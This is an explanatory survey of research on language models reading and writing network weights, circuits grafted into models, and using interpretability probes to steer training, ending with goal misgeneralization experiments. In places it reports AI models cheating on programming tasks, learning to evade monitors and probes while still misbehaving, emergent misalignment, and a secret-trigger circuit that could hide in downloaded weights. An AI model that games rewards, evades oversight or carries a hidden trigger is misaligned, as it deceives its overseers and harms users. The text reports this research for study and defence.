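It did this in much the same way a compiler would. Only 815 weights in the original Breakout network are nonzero, and many of those are so large that the units act as on/off switches. Two units track the ball's direction, four others compute which column it will land in, and the second layer moves the paddle there, regardless of the bricks.

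Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to turn a Breakout network back into Python code. They gave each model the weights and the game's source code but told it not to run the network. One took about four minutes and the other about six. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The two models also correctly decompiled weaker networks, including one that scored only 1 point, so their success did not depend on the network playing well.

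Models could write good game strategies as code before they could translate them into network weights. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 could write a Python program that scored 580 on Breakout, but its networks scored only about 31. Astra's networks score between half and two thirds as much as its own programs, so ordinary code still plays these games better.

There is no such simple program for recognising handwritten digits. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a digit classifier under the same conditions, without access to any images. Its three networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. A network of the same shape reached 96.7% after training, and comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gave 82.0%. Astra had described digits by strokes, loops and regions of ink. This worked fairly well for 0 and 1, but its networks recognised only about a fifth of the 9s.

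In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) got much better results by giving Claude Fable 5.2 feedback. The model wrote code to set the 5,994 weights of a small image network. After each of 50 attempts, it saw the network's accuracy on 10,000 training images and which digits the network had confused. The rules forbade fitting the weights to data automatically. Three runs reached 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% accuracy on new images.

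Claude also used 22 to 27 of the attempts in each run to measure properties of the images, then rebuilt its classifier from the measurements. Much of what the program lacked therefore still came from the data, but Claude could choose each detector deliberately. The classifier was about as accurate as a network after 50 steps of ordinary training.

Critics accept most of the measurements but think Takehi and colleagues overstate what they show. Maier points out that turning a hand-designed algorithm into weights does not show that a model understands weights produced by training. The original experiments also tested only one network per game and did not compare it with the same strategy written in ordinary code. The replication has partly filled these gaps.

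In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) notes that people have built small networks by hand for tasks that simple programs can solve. Goedecke likens writing weights to writing machine code, which language models can also do, though they do better by writing source code and compiling it.

In the best-known result from Takehi and colleagues, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small trained language model, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The model had often got stuck repeating itself, and the edit cut the share of answers that hit the length limit from 93% to 33%. As Maier says, the edit removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability.

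In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) objects that Astra used Python here and could run the model on practice problems. Only three experiments involved reading raw weights without tools, and those networks had at most 172,000 weights. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, likewise finds that language models can write small control networks from scratch, but they lack the precision to repair large language models without damaging them.

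Astra's reading of trained weights was also shallower than it first appeared. Astra named the games that trained networks played, but Goworek and colleagues found that the first layer is close to a map of where objects appear on the board. On new games, Astra recovered this layout but mostly missed the rules. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points to a simpler clue in image networks, whose shape alone can reveal what they were trained on.

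Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra to read the weights of a clean language model and a poisoned one, and identify which was poisoned. The poisoned model had been trained to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs when the poisoning lasted throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it came at the end, but it never found the keyword. Language models can therefore recover the full algorithm of a compiled network, but they have not yet done this for a network that learned from data.

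### Training a language model to imitate compiled code

A language model could be trained as usual but include a compiled part for tasks that have well-known programs, such as arithmetic. An earlier system used handwritten rules to decide when a compiled network should produce the next token. Vergara-Browne and Soto question whether this has any advantage over running ordinary code outside the model.

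Their own method, Tracr-Injection, compiles a program with Tracr and trains a language model to imitate the compiled network layer by layer. The loss has three parts:

L = L_task + L_alg + L_text

L_task measures errors on the task, and L_text keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to what they were before. L_alg compares activations. After each layer i, a learned linear map M translates the language model's activations hᵢ into the format of the compiled network's activations cᵢ:

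L_alg = average over layers of [ 1 − cos(M hᵢ, cᵢ) ]

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a perfect match makes this part zero.

A model could satisfy L_alg alone by holding the right values without using them, which is a weakness of any loss that works through a probe. After the last matched layer, Vergara-Browne and Soto therefore keep the part of the activations that M reads and replace the rest with activations from another training example. The model then has to rely on the part that encodes the program's variables to answer correctly. In a later test, adding noise to this part did much more damage than adding noise in random directions, which is good evidence that the model uses it.

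They tried the method on GPT-2-large with three programs. One checks that each type of bracket is balanced, regardless of how the types overlap. The others add whole numbers and count how often "x" appears. On examples like those in training, the model scored between 95.0% and 99.9%, and ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on all three tasks. Unfamiliar examples gave more varied results:

| Test | Tracr-Injection | Fine-tuning |
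|---|---|---|
| Brackets, almost balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets, three times as long | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets, an additional type | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Addition, chains of carries | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition, four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting, three times as long | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Counting, only "x" | 21.9% | 33.3% |

The compiled programs do not cover all of these cases, so some failures are expected, but Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model probably stops representing the program's variables when the input is very different from its training data. The compiled network is exact, but the language model has only learned to imitate it and, like any trained network, can depart from it. They used one model and one random seed, so it is unclear how far the improvement on brackets would carry over to other runs.

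### Grafting a circuit without training

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) avoids imitation by adding the compiled weights directly to a finished language model, the host, without any gradient steps. Each position gets extra activations, such as 1,140 beside the original 2,560 in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B. Inside the layers, all weights that would connect the old and new activations are zero. The circuit reads the digits and operators from the input tokens, computes the answer in its own activations, and affects the host's output only when it has a digit to write.

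The main difficulty is normalisation, which rescales all the activations at a position according to their average size. The host and the circuit share this step, so each could disturb the other. The added activations are small, but they increase the number over which the model takes the average, from d to d + K. The host's activations would come out too large, and Sah corrects this by multiplying them by

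√(d / (d + K)) = √(2,560 / 3,700) ≈ 0.83

In the other direction, the host's activations rescale the circuit's values by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold between tokens. A 7 might arrive as 0.7 or as 70. The circuit therefore carries a reference value of 1 alongside its data. When the 7 arrives as 0.7, the reference arrives as 0.1, and dividing 0.7 by 0.1 recovers the 7. Feed-forward units cannot divide, but a sum over many units whose scales increase by a constant ratio approximates division very closely. Changing the rescaling factor changes which units contribute most but barely changes the total.

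Sah tested addition, subtraction and multiplication of numbers with up to six digits.

| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.7% | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 12,800 examples | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| With grafted circuit | 96.7% | 99.7% |

On 1,200 problems, the circuits' own digits were correct 99.17% of the time in Granite and 100% in Qwen. Granite's few errors came from rounding, since most language models store numbers with only 16 bits. Running the circuit with 32 bits raised its score to 100%. Fine-tuning took only 400 steps and made Qwen worse than before, so longer or better training would probably narrow the gap. But that training would not come with a proof that every carry is correct, which the circuit has for 32-bit arithmetic.

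The circuit covers a narrow range of inputs. Multiplication works only if the product fits in about seven digits, and the main version has no division. The circuit stays inactive for longer numbers, decimals, chains of operations, and even a sum such as "888+-25=", which has no space between the signs. It stayed inactive on all 11,134 test texts outside its range. Adding the circuit did no measurable harm on 4,392 questions about other subjects, where the two host models scored 0.46 and 0.23 percentage points higher with it than without it.

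This inactivity is also a security risk. Someone could graft a harmful circuit that reacts only to a secret input, and tests of the model's behaviour would be unlikely to find it. Sah recommends inspecting the weights of downloaded models for blocks that are unusually separate from the rest.

### How the host uses a compiled part

Even when a circuit's algorithm is known, the host model can misuse its result. Granite normally writes numbers in chunks of up to three digits, but an early version of Sah's circuit produced one digit at a time. With that version, the share of 60 school mathematics problems that Granite solved fell from 68.33% to 36.67%. In 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong, the circuit had calculated correctly, but Granite misread the unfamiliar format, in some cases as decimals, and continued from the wrong number. When Sah changed the circuit to write digits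 in the usual chunks, the score recovered to 70.00%.

Granite could also make an answer wrong after the circuit had finished. When a prompt contained only the sum, it sometimes added a decimal point and more digits after the correct whole number. Counting those additions as errors, 87.0% of answers to these prompts were right, compared with 98.25% when the sum appeared in a sentence.

The host may also use a compiled part for the wrong task. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) compiled a small story generator into 40 layers that they added to Qwen3.5-0.8B. A separate program prompts the host to classify whether each message requests a story and activates the generator if the host favours "yes". In a test of 60 messages, the host recognised all 30 story requests but also sent four other messages to the generator, including a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower.

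Unlike Sah's circuit, the story generator uses an algorithm that was learned in training, not written by a person. Chawla and Dhiman first trained the generator, restricting it to whole-number weights and on/off units so that the added layers could reproduce it exactly. In their tests, the compiled copy produced the same characters as the original. But exact compilation does not make the learned algorithm any easier to understand.

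Turkcan suggests compiling safety-critical rules into a model that interprets camera images or other sensor data, so that the rules always run correctly. A rule to brake for pedestrians would work as written whenever the learned part of the model classified something as a pedestrian, but would do nothing if the learned part missed one.

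## Using interpretability tools to guide training

Engineers can compile a rule about braking for pedestrians because they can write it down. For most of what a large language model does, designers can specify only part of what they want, such as a concept the model should use or one it should not learn from its training data. The methods in this section try to control whether a model learns something at all, whereas gradient routing controls where in the network it is stored.

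To set such a partial target, the designer has to find the concept inside the network. Interpretability tools usually represent it as a direction. If h is the list of activations at one position, a direction v is a list of the same length, scaled so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. The dot product h · v, which is the sum of the products of matching numbers, measures how much of the concept is present. Directions can come from probes or from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few of thousands of directions, called features. People or language models then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

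### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with hidden security holes. The models then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Both "write insecure code" and "be malicious" fit the training examples, much as the counting and nesting rules both fit the strings of parentheses. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that the broader rule, "be malicious", is easier to learn because it takes smaller changes to the weights.

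In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) try to keep the model from learning the broad lesson during training. Their method has four steps.

1. Collect directions that may matter for the task, either from a sparse autoencoder or from a statistical analysis of how the activations vary.
2. Read the texts that activate each direction most, and mark the directions that stand for unwanted concepts.
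3. Fine-tune on the original data, but remove the marked directions from the activations on every forward pass.
4. Stop removing them when training ends.

Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

A model with two weights shows why controlling how a model computes during training can change what it learns. Its output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is a misleading cue and x₂ is the proper evidence. In the training data, both inputs are always 1 and the right answer is 1. If both weights start at 0, ordinary training brings each to 0.5, so the model later outputs 0.5 when only the cue is present. If the designer instead removes x₁ during training, w₁ stays at 0 and w₂ rises to 1. When x₁ is restored after training, the model outputs 0 for the cue alone and 1 for the evidence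 alone.

Casademunt and colleagues tried this on insecure code and on two multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue pointed to the right answer throughout training. On the code task, the model gave about a tenth as many misaligned answers as it did with ordinary fine-tuning, and it did no worse on the task it was trained for. They did not have to change the training data or collect examples of situations where the model might go wrong.

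The method needs a person who can recognise the unwanted concept among the candidates, and another way to fit the data. In the example, w₂ could take over from w₁. If only the cue had predicted the answer, training would have pushed a large network towards rebuilding the cue somewhere else in its activations.

### Why deleting part of the gradient fails

Goodfire gives an example in which a model trains on texts that do simple arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. To see both lessons, the company computes a score for each feature of a sparse autoencoder:

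scoreᵢ = average over tokens of aᵢ · (dᵢ · g)

Here aᵢ is the feature's activity, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient of the loss at those activations. Features for pirate speech stand out, but so do some that have little to do with either lesson, such as one for encouraging language and one for phrases that begin with "So".

According to Goodfire, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns another way to express the concept. Suppose that the strength of pirate speech is p = w₁ + w₂, that p = 1 fits the training texts best, and that the interpretability tool has labelled only w₁. Both weights start at zero, and ordinary training brings each to 0.5. If the designer deletes the gradient for w₁, it stays at zero, and the remaining error pushes w₂ up to 1. The model then talks like a pirate as much as it would have after ordinary training, but a tool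 that reads only w₁ can't detect this.

Goodfire's slogan for avoiding this is to not fight gradient descent, which in practice means arranging training so that learning the unwanted concept no longer reduces the error.

### Adding the unwanted trait in advance

Preventative steering does this by supplying the trait from outside. In the pirate example, the designer adds 1 to p during training. The output already matches the texts, so the error is zero and neither weight changes. After training, the designer removes the 1, and p returns to 0.

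Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Persona Vectors*, a project with Anthropic. A persona vector is the direction for a character trait, such as being evil. To compute it, a researcher asks the model the same questions under two sets of instructions, one telling it to be evil and one telling it to be helpful. Another language model checks that the answers really differ in the intended way. The vector e is the difference between the average activations:

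e = average h (evil answers) − average h (helpful answers)

During fine-tuning, the designer replaces the activation h at one layer with h + α · e, where e is a vector and α sets the strength. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the model then no longer needs to shift in the direction of e itself to fit the data.

Kaczér and colleagues independently tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned it on subtly harmful answers in four subjects, then asked it 24 general questions and had another model grade the replies. They also asked it about the subject of the training data.

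| Training data | General questions, ordinary | General questions, steered | Same subject, ordinary | Same subject, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 0.08% | 51.60% | 51.28% |
| Law | 25.29% | 1.00% | 22.73% | 3.93% |
| Medicine | 19.75% | 0.17% | 51.73% | 29.67% |
| Security | 26.25% | 1.75% | 16.83% | 6.17% |

The figures are shares of misaligned answers. Steering cut them by 96.6% on average for general questions. The last two columns test whether the model still learned what was in the data, so a lower figure there counts against the method. On code, steering almost perfectly separated learning what was in the data from becoming misaligned more broadly, but on law and security it blocked most of both.

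Without using interpretability tools, Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5% ordinary examples into the training data, choosing examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. This reduced misaligned answers to general questions by 94.3%, nearly as much as steering did. The models learned the subject as well as they did without the added examples, and better than steered models did. Steered models gave fewer incoherent answers, however. All these scores come from single runs.

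Steering did not slow the learning of two harmless tasks, and scores on questions in Faroese even rose, from 41.6% to 48.8%. However, it hurt performance in reinforcement learning. Without steering, a smaller Qwen model improved from 66.33% to 90.66% on mathematics problems. With weak steering using the evil vector, it finished at 66.00%, and with stronger steering at 38.33%. This is probably because the model writes its own practice attempts in reinforcement learning and the vector distorts them, whereas the text in fine-tuning comes from a fixed dataset.

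Inoculation prompting gets a similar effect by putting an instruction such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" in front of the training examples and leaving it out after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) recommends it as simpler than steering because only the prompt changes. In tests by Kaczér and colleagues, it did not disturb reinforcement learning, but 17.88% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers were still misaligned after training on security. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common fixes, including inoculation prompting, can leave misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. That work did not cover preventative steering, but the same concern applies because a steered model also trains under one condition and runs under another.

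*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker suppression of two other traits, hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Without steering, fine-tuning three models on data that displayed the trait raised it from 4–34% to 89–100%. Under the strongest steering, sycophancy was still 27.9–76.4% and hallucination 70.0–94.6%. This data mainly taught the trait, so the models may have had little else to learn from it. The steering may also have been too weak. In the pirate example, adding 0.6 instead of 1 leaves 0.4 for the weights to learn.

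The hallucination vector had a larger effect on compliance with harmful requests, which it was not intended to change. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard test fell from 61.0% to 22.0% on a Llama model, and from 91.2% to 6.3% on the largest Qwen model. Part of this improvement may only undo damage from the fine-tuning data. On Llama, the sycophancy vector raised the share from 8.2% to 11.9%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller shifts could be noise. The large ones are hard to dismiss, and they mean that a direction labelled "hallucination" also affects other behaviour. A designer who sets a target in terms of such a label will therefore change that other behaviour too.

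### A probe as the source of reward

While ablation and steering keep a concept out, Goodfire's work on hallucinations tries to get a model to act on a concept it already has. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that a model's activations often contain a usable signal about whether a claim is true, even when the text it writes doesn't reflect that signal. In its summary of the paper, Goodfire suggests that the prompt may not make clear that the task calls for facts, since people also ask models for fiction, and that earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers.

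Checking facts during reinforcement learning is expensive because every claim has to be looked up. Prasad and colleagues did the lookups only once. They took long answers from Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims with web search, and trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts.

1. One probe marks each stretch of text that makes a factual claim.
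2. Another estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If the claim looks false, the model decides in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a reply.
4. A further probe scores the reply. There is one for retractions and one for corrections.

The reward is the probe's score multiplied by the original Gemma's scores for legibility and staying on topic, so a reply that scores well on the probe but makes no sense gets a low reward. Computing the reward for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

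The probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text written by the model in training. If the probe instead read the activations of the model in training, the same false sentence could get a different score whenever those activations shifted, and training would reinforce any shift that raised the score. With a frozen copy, the same text always gets the same score, so the model can raise its score only by changing what it writes.

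Goodfire puts it differently and says that the gradient cannot flow through the probe. That is true, but standard reinforcement learning would not send it there in any case. The update has the form

change in weights ∝ R · (slope of the log-probability of the text)

and the reward R enters only as a number. As *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) explains, drawing on a proof by Taufeeque and colleagues, no term in this formula tells the model how to adjust its activations to suit the probe. Any such pressure is indirect, and it is the indirect route through shifting activations that freezing closes.

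Freezing the copy also makes the reward depend only on the text, because the copy's activations do. The reward is higher for text that the original model would internally class as a good correction, but it does not constrain how the trained model produces that text. Strictly speaking, this is outcome supervision with a judge that takes unusually little compute to run.

The main result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, has three parts. Without inserted corrections, the trained model makes 10% fewer false claims. Inserting corrections as the model writes adds another 35 points by reducing false claims in the rest of the answer. The remaining 13 points come from the corrections themselves. Even without this training, the original model achieves a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. The 58% figure also depends on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each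 correction.

The trained model averaged 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not get its 10% by saying less. Its largest loss on ten standard tests was two percentage points. The probes on the finished system caught 56% of false claims, and the model handled 42% of those badly. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any consistent mistake it made would count as success, although Prasad and colleagues also audited the labels by hand.

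After training, the reward probes selected corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's. Many people had expected a detector to lose its value once it was used as a reward. This comparison is direct evidence that it doesn't have to, though it used only one random seed and one behaviour.

### What Goodfire means by intentional design

The hallucination work is the first published piece of a programme that Goodfire calls intentional design. Developers currently train a model, test it, change the data and train again. Goodfire wants to see what each example would teach the model before training on it, and to choose what the model learns. In the pirate case, a user could write "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", and the system would match the request to labelled features and keep the model from learning that behaviour. In a more ambitious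 version, a language model with a written constitution would monitor the learning from every example and decide what the model in training should generalise from it.

In February 2026, Goodfire said that its techniques could shape "relatively simple behaviors". The techniques are mostly for selective learning, unlearning, speeding up generalisation and rewiring small circuits. The company also said it had algorithms that handle the pirate example, but it did not describe them or give measurements. Its long-term aim is to specify arbitrary complex computations and have training reliably produce or remove them. That would come close to a full process-level target for a large model, and nothing Goodfire had shown by then was near it.

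Several problems limit the use of interpretability tools to guide training. Current tools describe activations better than they describe weights or gradients. The meaning of a model's parts can also change during training, which makes earlier labels inaccurate. And many concepts do not fit a single direction. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* in March 2026, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath gave the example of the days of the week, which models tend to arrange in a loop. A designer who wants to change how a model treats weekdays gains little from adjusting each day separately as it appears in the data. The interviewer's introduction reports that Goodfire considers the techniques immature and probably not yet fit for the most capable models.

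Goodfire has continued in this direction. In June 2026 it published a paper on predicting, before training starts, what a dataset will teach a model. In July it opened a private test of Silico, a training platform, and published a reproduction of the hallucination method on it. That announcement revived an argument about whether anyone should use interpretability tools to guide training.

### The case against training on a detector

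Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, objected in 2022 that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned this into a rule. If a model produces an output X by a method M, and people use a technique T to learn what M is, they should train only on X, because they rely on T to detect misbehavior. The rule is hard to follow because a developer who repairs a training task after T exposes some cheating is already selecting, slightly, for cheating that T does not expose.

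How much this matters depends on how many bad models training on the detector would fix and how many it would make undetectable. Suppose that of 100 models trained without the detector, 60 are sound, 30 are bad in a way that the detector catches, and 10 are bad in a way that it misses. A developer who saves the detector for testing throws out the 30, and 10 of the remaining 70 are bad, or 14%. If the developer trains on the detector instead, each of the 30 becomes either sound or undetectably bad. If three become undetectable, 13% of all the models are bad, which is slightly better than saving the detector for testing. If six do, 16% are bad, which is worse. This comparison assumes that the developer really would throw out a finished model, which is expensive. Yudkowsky's sentence is compatible with either case, since he says that both effects occur but not how large they are.

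Results so far vary with the setting. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reviews experiments in which Taufeeque and colleagues trained four models on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. They combined a strong penalty from a probe with a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour. All four models then solved the tasks honestly, and passed the tests as often as models that never had a reason to cheat. In another experiment, a probe that was right only about 80% of the time stopped the cheating in every run, though a minority of those runs showed signs of evasion. The probe outperformed a perfect monitor that the experimenters had deliberately degraded to 90% accuracy. In other experiments, models learned to evade the monitor while still misbehaving.

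So the rule doesn't always hold, but it is a fair warning about what can happen. It was also about models whose misbehaviour people have no other way to see, whereas in all of these experiments the researchers could check the true answer. That is how they know whether the detector kept working.

### Two defences of the research

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worked on concept ablation fine-tuning, defended research on using interpretability tools in training in February 2026. He argues that all training optimises for an imperfect measure of what people want. Developers accept this when they train on a model's behaviour, and he says experiments should determine whether measures based on its activations become any less reliable under training. Some goals may also be easier to specify in terms of activations, such as having a model act well for the right reasons and not because it has noticed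 a test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively takes the same position, but acknowledges that such training partly rewards hidden misbehaviour.

Nanda argues that these methods should work better when the model has an acceptable alternative to breaking the intervention. The intervention then only has to be harder to break than the alternative is to learn. If the model can do well only by breaking the intervention, the intervention has to withstand everything that gradient descent can find. Most of the results so far fit this account. For example, a model trained on insecure code can learn only to write insecure code, a model that hallucinates can admit that it doesn't know, and a programming model can solve the problem. The results with steering fit less well. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, an acceptable solution was plainly available and steering suppressed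 the trait, but the model failed to learn the task.

He is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model changes, because they might teach the model to represent things in ways no probe can read. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, retraining the probe made little difference to how honest the models became. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show whether other tools become less effective.

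Nanda did not propose using these techniques on frontier models, and he expected the engineering effort to keep developers from trying soon. Some who replied to him thought that adding a probe to the reward would take only a few days. If they are right, whether developers try it depends more on their restraint than on the difficulty.

Steven Byrnes, whose work draws on neuroscience, concedes much more to the critics. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he calls their argument entirely right about the straightforward approach to language models, but defends a different design, which he thinks the human brain uses. People feel bad when they believe that a friend is suffering, even one far away, so the brain's reward system must be reading beliefs. Yet people do not generally stop believing unpleasant things about their friends. Byrnes explains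 this by saying that the brain updates beliefs separately, to predict the world better, and that reward changes only what a person wants, so it cannot directly corrupt the beliefs that it reads.

A few days later he corrected himself, noting that if a deceptive plan that does not set off the alarm arises by chance, reward will make it more frequent, even though nothing pushed the system to invent it. He still considers the design less obviously doomed than the alternative.

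No experiment on language models has tested this directly, because they have no known division between beliefs and desires. One reader suggested using gradient routing to create one. Goodfire's frozen copy has the property in a crude form, since training never changes the network that the probe reads. Byrnes's correction also applies here, because the model could still produce a false correction that the frozen copy happens to rate highly, and training would then reinforce it.

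### Training with one set of tools and testing with another

Goodfire's answer to Mowshowitz is to use different tools for training and for testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, because they have to run on every example. A test before release happens once, so it can use slower tools that take more compute, such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The testing tools should still be reliable as long as nobody uses them in training.

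The proposal depends on the two groups of tools failing for different reasons. Goodfire acknowledges that its most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, and calls the idea hypothetical. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* likewise allows training on activations only if developers hold back some measures that do not fail together with the ones in use. Researchers are still studying how much different tools fail together.

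An interpretability tool can also stop working even if it is held back from training. Taufeeque and colleagues tested general deception probes on models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning on a programming task that rewarded cheating. The training did not use the probes. Before it, the probes ranked a deceptive example above an honest one about 99% of the time. Afterwards, they did so between 38% and 66% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The models had also become more willing to say that this kind of cheating was acceptable, so they may no longer have represented it as deception.

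A new probe, trained on examples of this particular cheating, separated the two perfectly, so the information was still in the activations but in a different place. Training that probe required labelled examples of the cheating, which a developer testing for unknown misbehaviour does not have.

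## Whether process-level targets reduce goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the training reward is correct, because an unintended goal may earn the same reward as the intended one during training. A process-level target might prevent this by favouring the intended goal where the reward does not distinguish between the two. Researchers have produced goal misgeneralization many times in small agents, but they have tested process-level targets against it much less, and mostly on related problems.

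### CoinRun and other early experiments

CoinRun is a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents handle new levels. The agent starts at the far left, must avoid monsters and other obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching the single coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random for trained agents, which generally ignored it and kept running to the right.

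An agent that only runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible in *Goal Misgeneralization*, and their agent's score hardly changed.

The agents in the original experiment had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic had learned to value the wall at the end of the level, while the actor had learned to move right. The critic's estimates rose near the end of the level, were highest when the agent stood at the wall, and were about the same with and without a coin. But when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the actor walked straight through it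 all 114 times it got there.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough to largely solve the problem.

Both groups found the same kind of failure in other tasks. The first three rows come from Langosco and colleagues and the last three from Shah and colleagues.

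| Task | Training | Test | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese in a maze | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Find the yellow line | One yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
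| Gather apples, with shields against monsters | 25 steps, with monsters almost always present | 200 steps, with the monsters soon gone | Kept gathering shields |
| Visit spheres in the right order | A partner shows the right order | A partner shows a wrong order | Followed the partner and did worse than a random agent |
| Work out sums such as x + y − 3 | Ten examples in a prompt, each with two unknowns | No unknowns | Asked "What's 6?" before answering |

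Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system could still do the intended task, perhaps after a little tuning, but behaves as if it had a different goal. When they turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which doesn't count because the agent had lost competence. Since their definition concerns only behaviour, a network can misgeneralize without representing a goal. The CoinRun actor may be an example, since moving right doesn't require representing a destination.

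### Which goals agents learn

Experimenters designed most of these demonstrations to produce the failure, so the results do not show how common it is. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied the failure more systematically by training 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents had the same goal throughout training, and the other 96 had one goal in each of two stages. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair.

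The agents' choices were surprisingly predictable. For each agent, Brown and Young scored every object so that a larger difference between two scores meant a stronger preference. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Goals from the first stage also persisted through the second. When the goals from the two stages shared a feature, such as a shape, the agent valued that feature more and learned to value the new feature less.

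Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines preferred colour. Which feature an agent comes to prefer evidently depends on the details of the task and the network, so a designer can't assume it will be the intended one. Early goals also persisted, which is a reason to doubt that a target applied only in the last stage of training would remove what earlier stages had taught. Brown and Young trained each agent once, on a single kind of maze, and did not test any such target.

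### Why look beyond behaviour

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal reason for wanting more than a reward. The paper calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. If the two goals require very different behaviour elsewhere, and the training method may produce any agent that is fully competent in training, then it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. This is because an agent with the wrong goal can also be fully competent in training.

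Friedl and colleagues apply their work mainly to honesty. If an engineer trains a model to judge whether code is correct, and grades all its answers correctly, the model could learn to report whether the code is correct. It could also learn to report what the engineer would think, which gives the same answers until someone submits code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that correct grades alone cannot guarantee that the model learns to be honest. The result is worse if the engineer makes systematic mistakes in training, because the model must then reproduce those mistakes to be fully competent at the training task.

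These results show what may happen, but not how likely it is. Training has its own tendencies, as the maze agents show, and these may sometimes favour the intended goal. The theorem also doesn't rule out a remedy, because it covers only methods that are indifferent between equally competent agents, and a process-level target can favour some of these agents over others. Shah and colleagues suggested something similar in 2022, using interpretability tools to select models that give good outputs "for good reasons", but warned that this might select a model that also deceives the tools.

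### A constructed example with a coin

Whether a target can separate two goals depends on what it constrains. A hypothetical version of CoinRun illustrates this. Each level is a row of numbered squares, with the agent on square p, the coin on square c, and the last square numbered e. The target algorithm has one variable, "coin position", and moves the agent right if this is greater than p and left if it is smaller. In training, the coin is always on the last square, so c = e.

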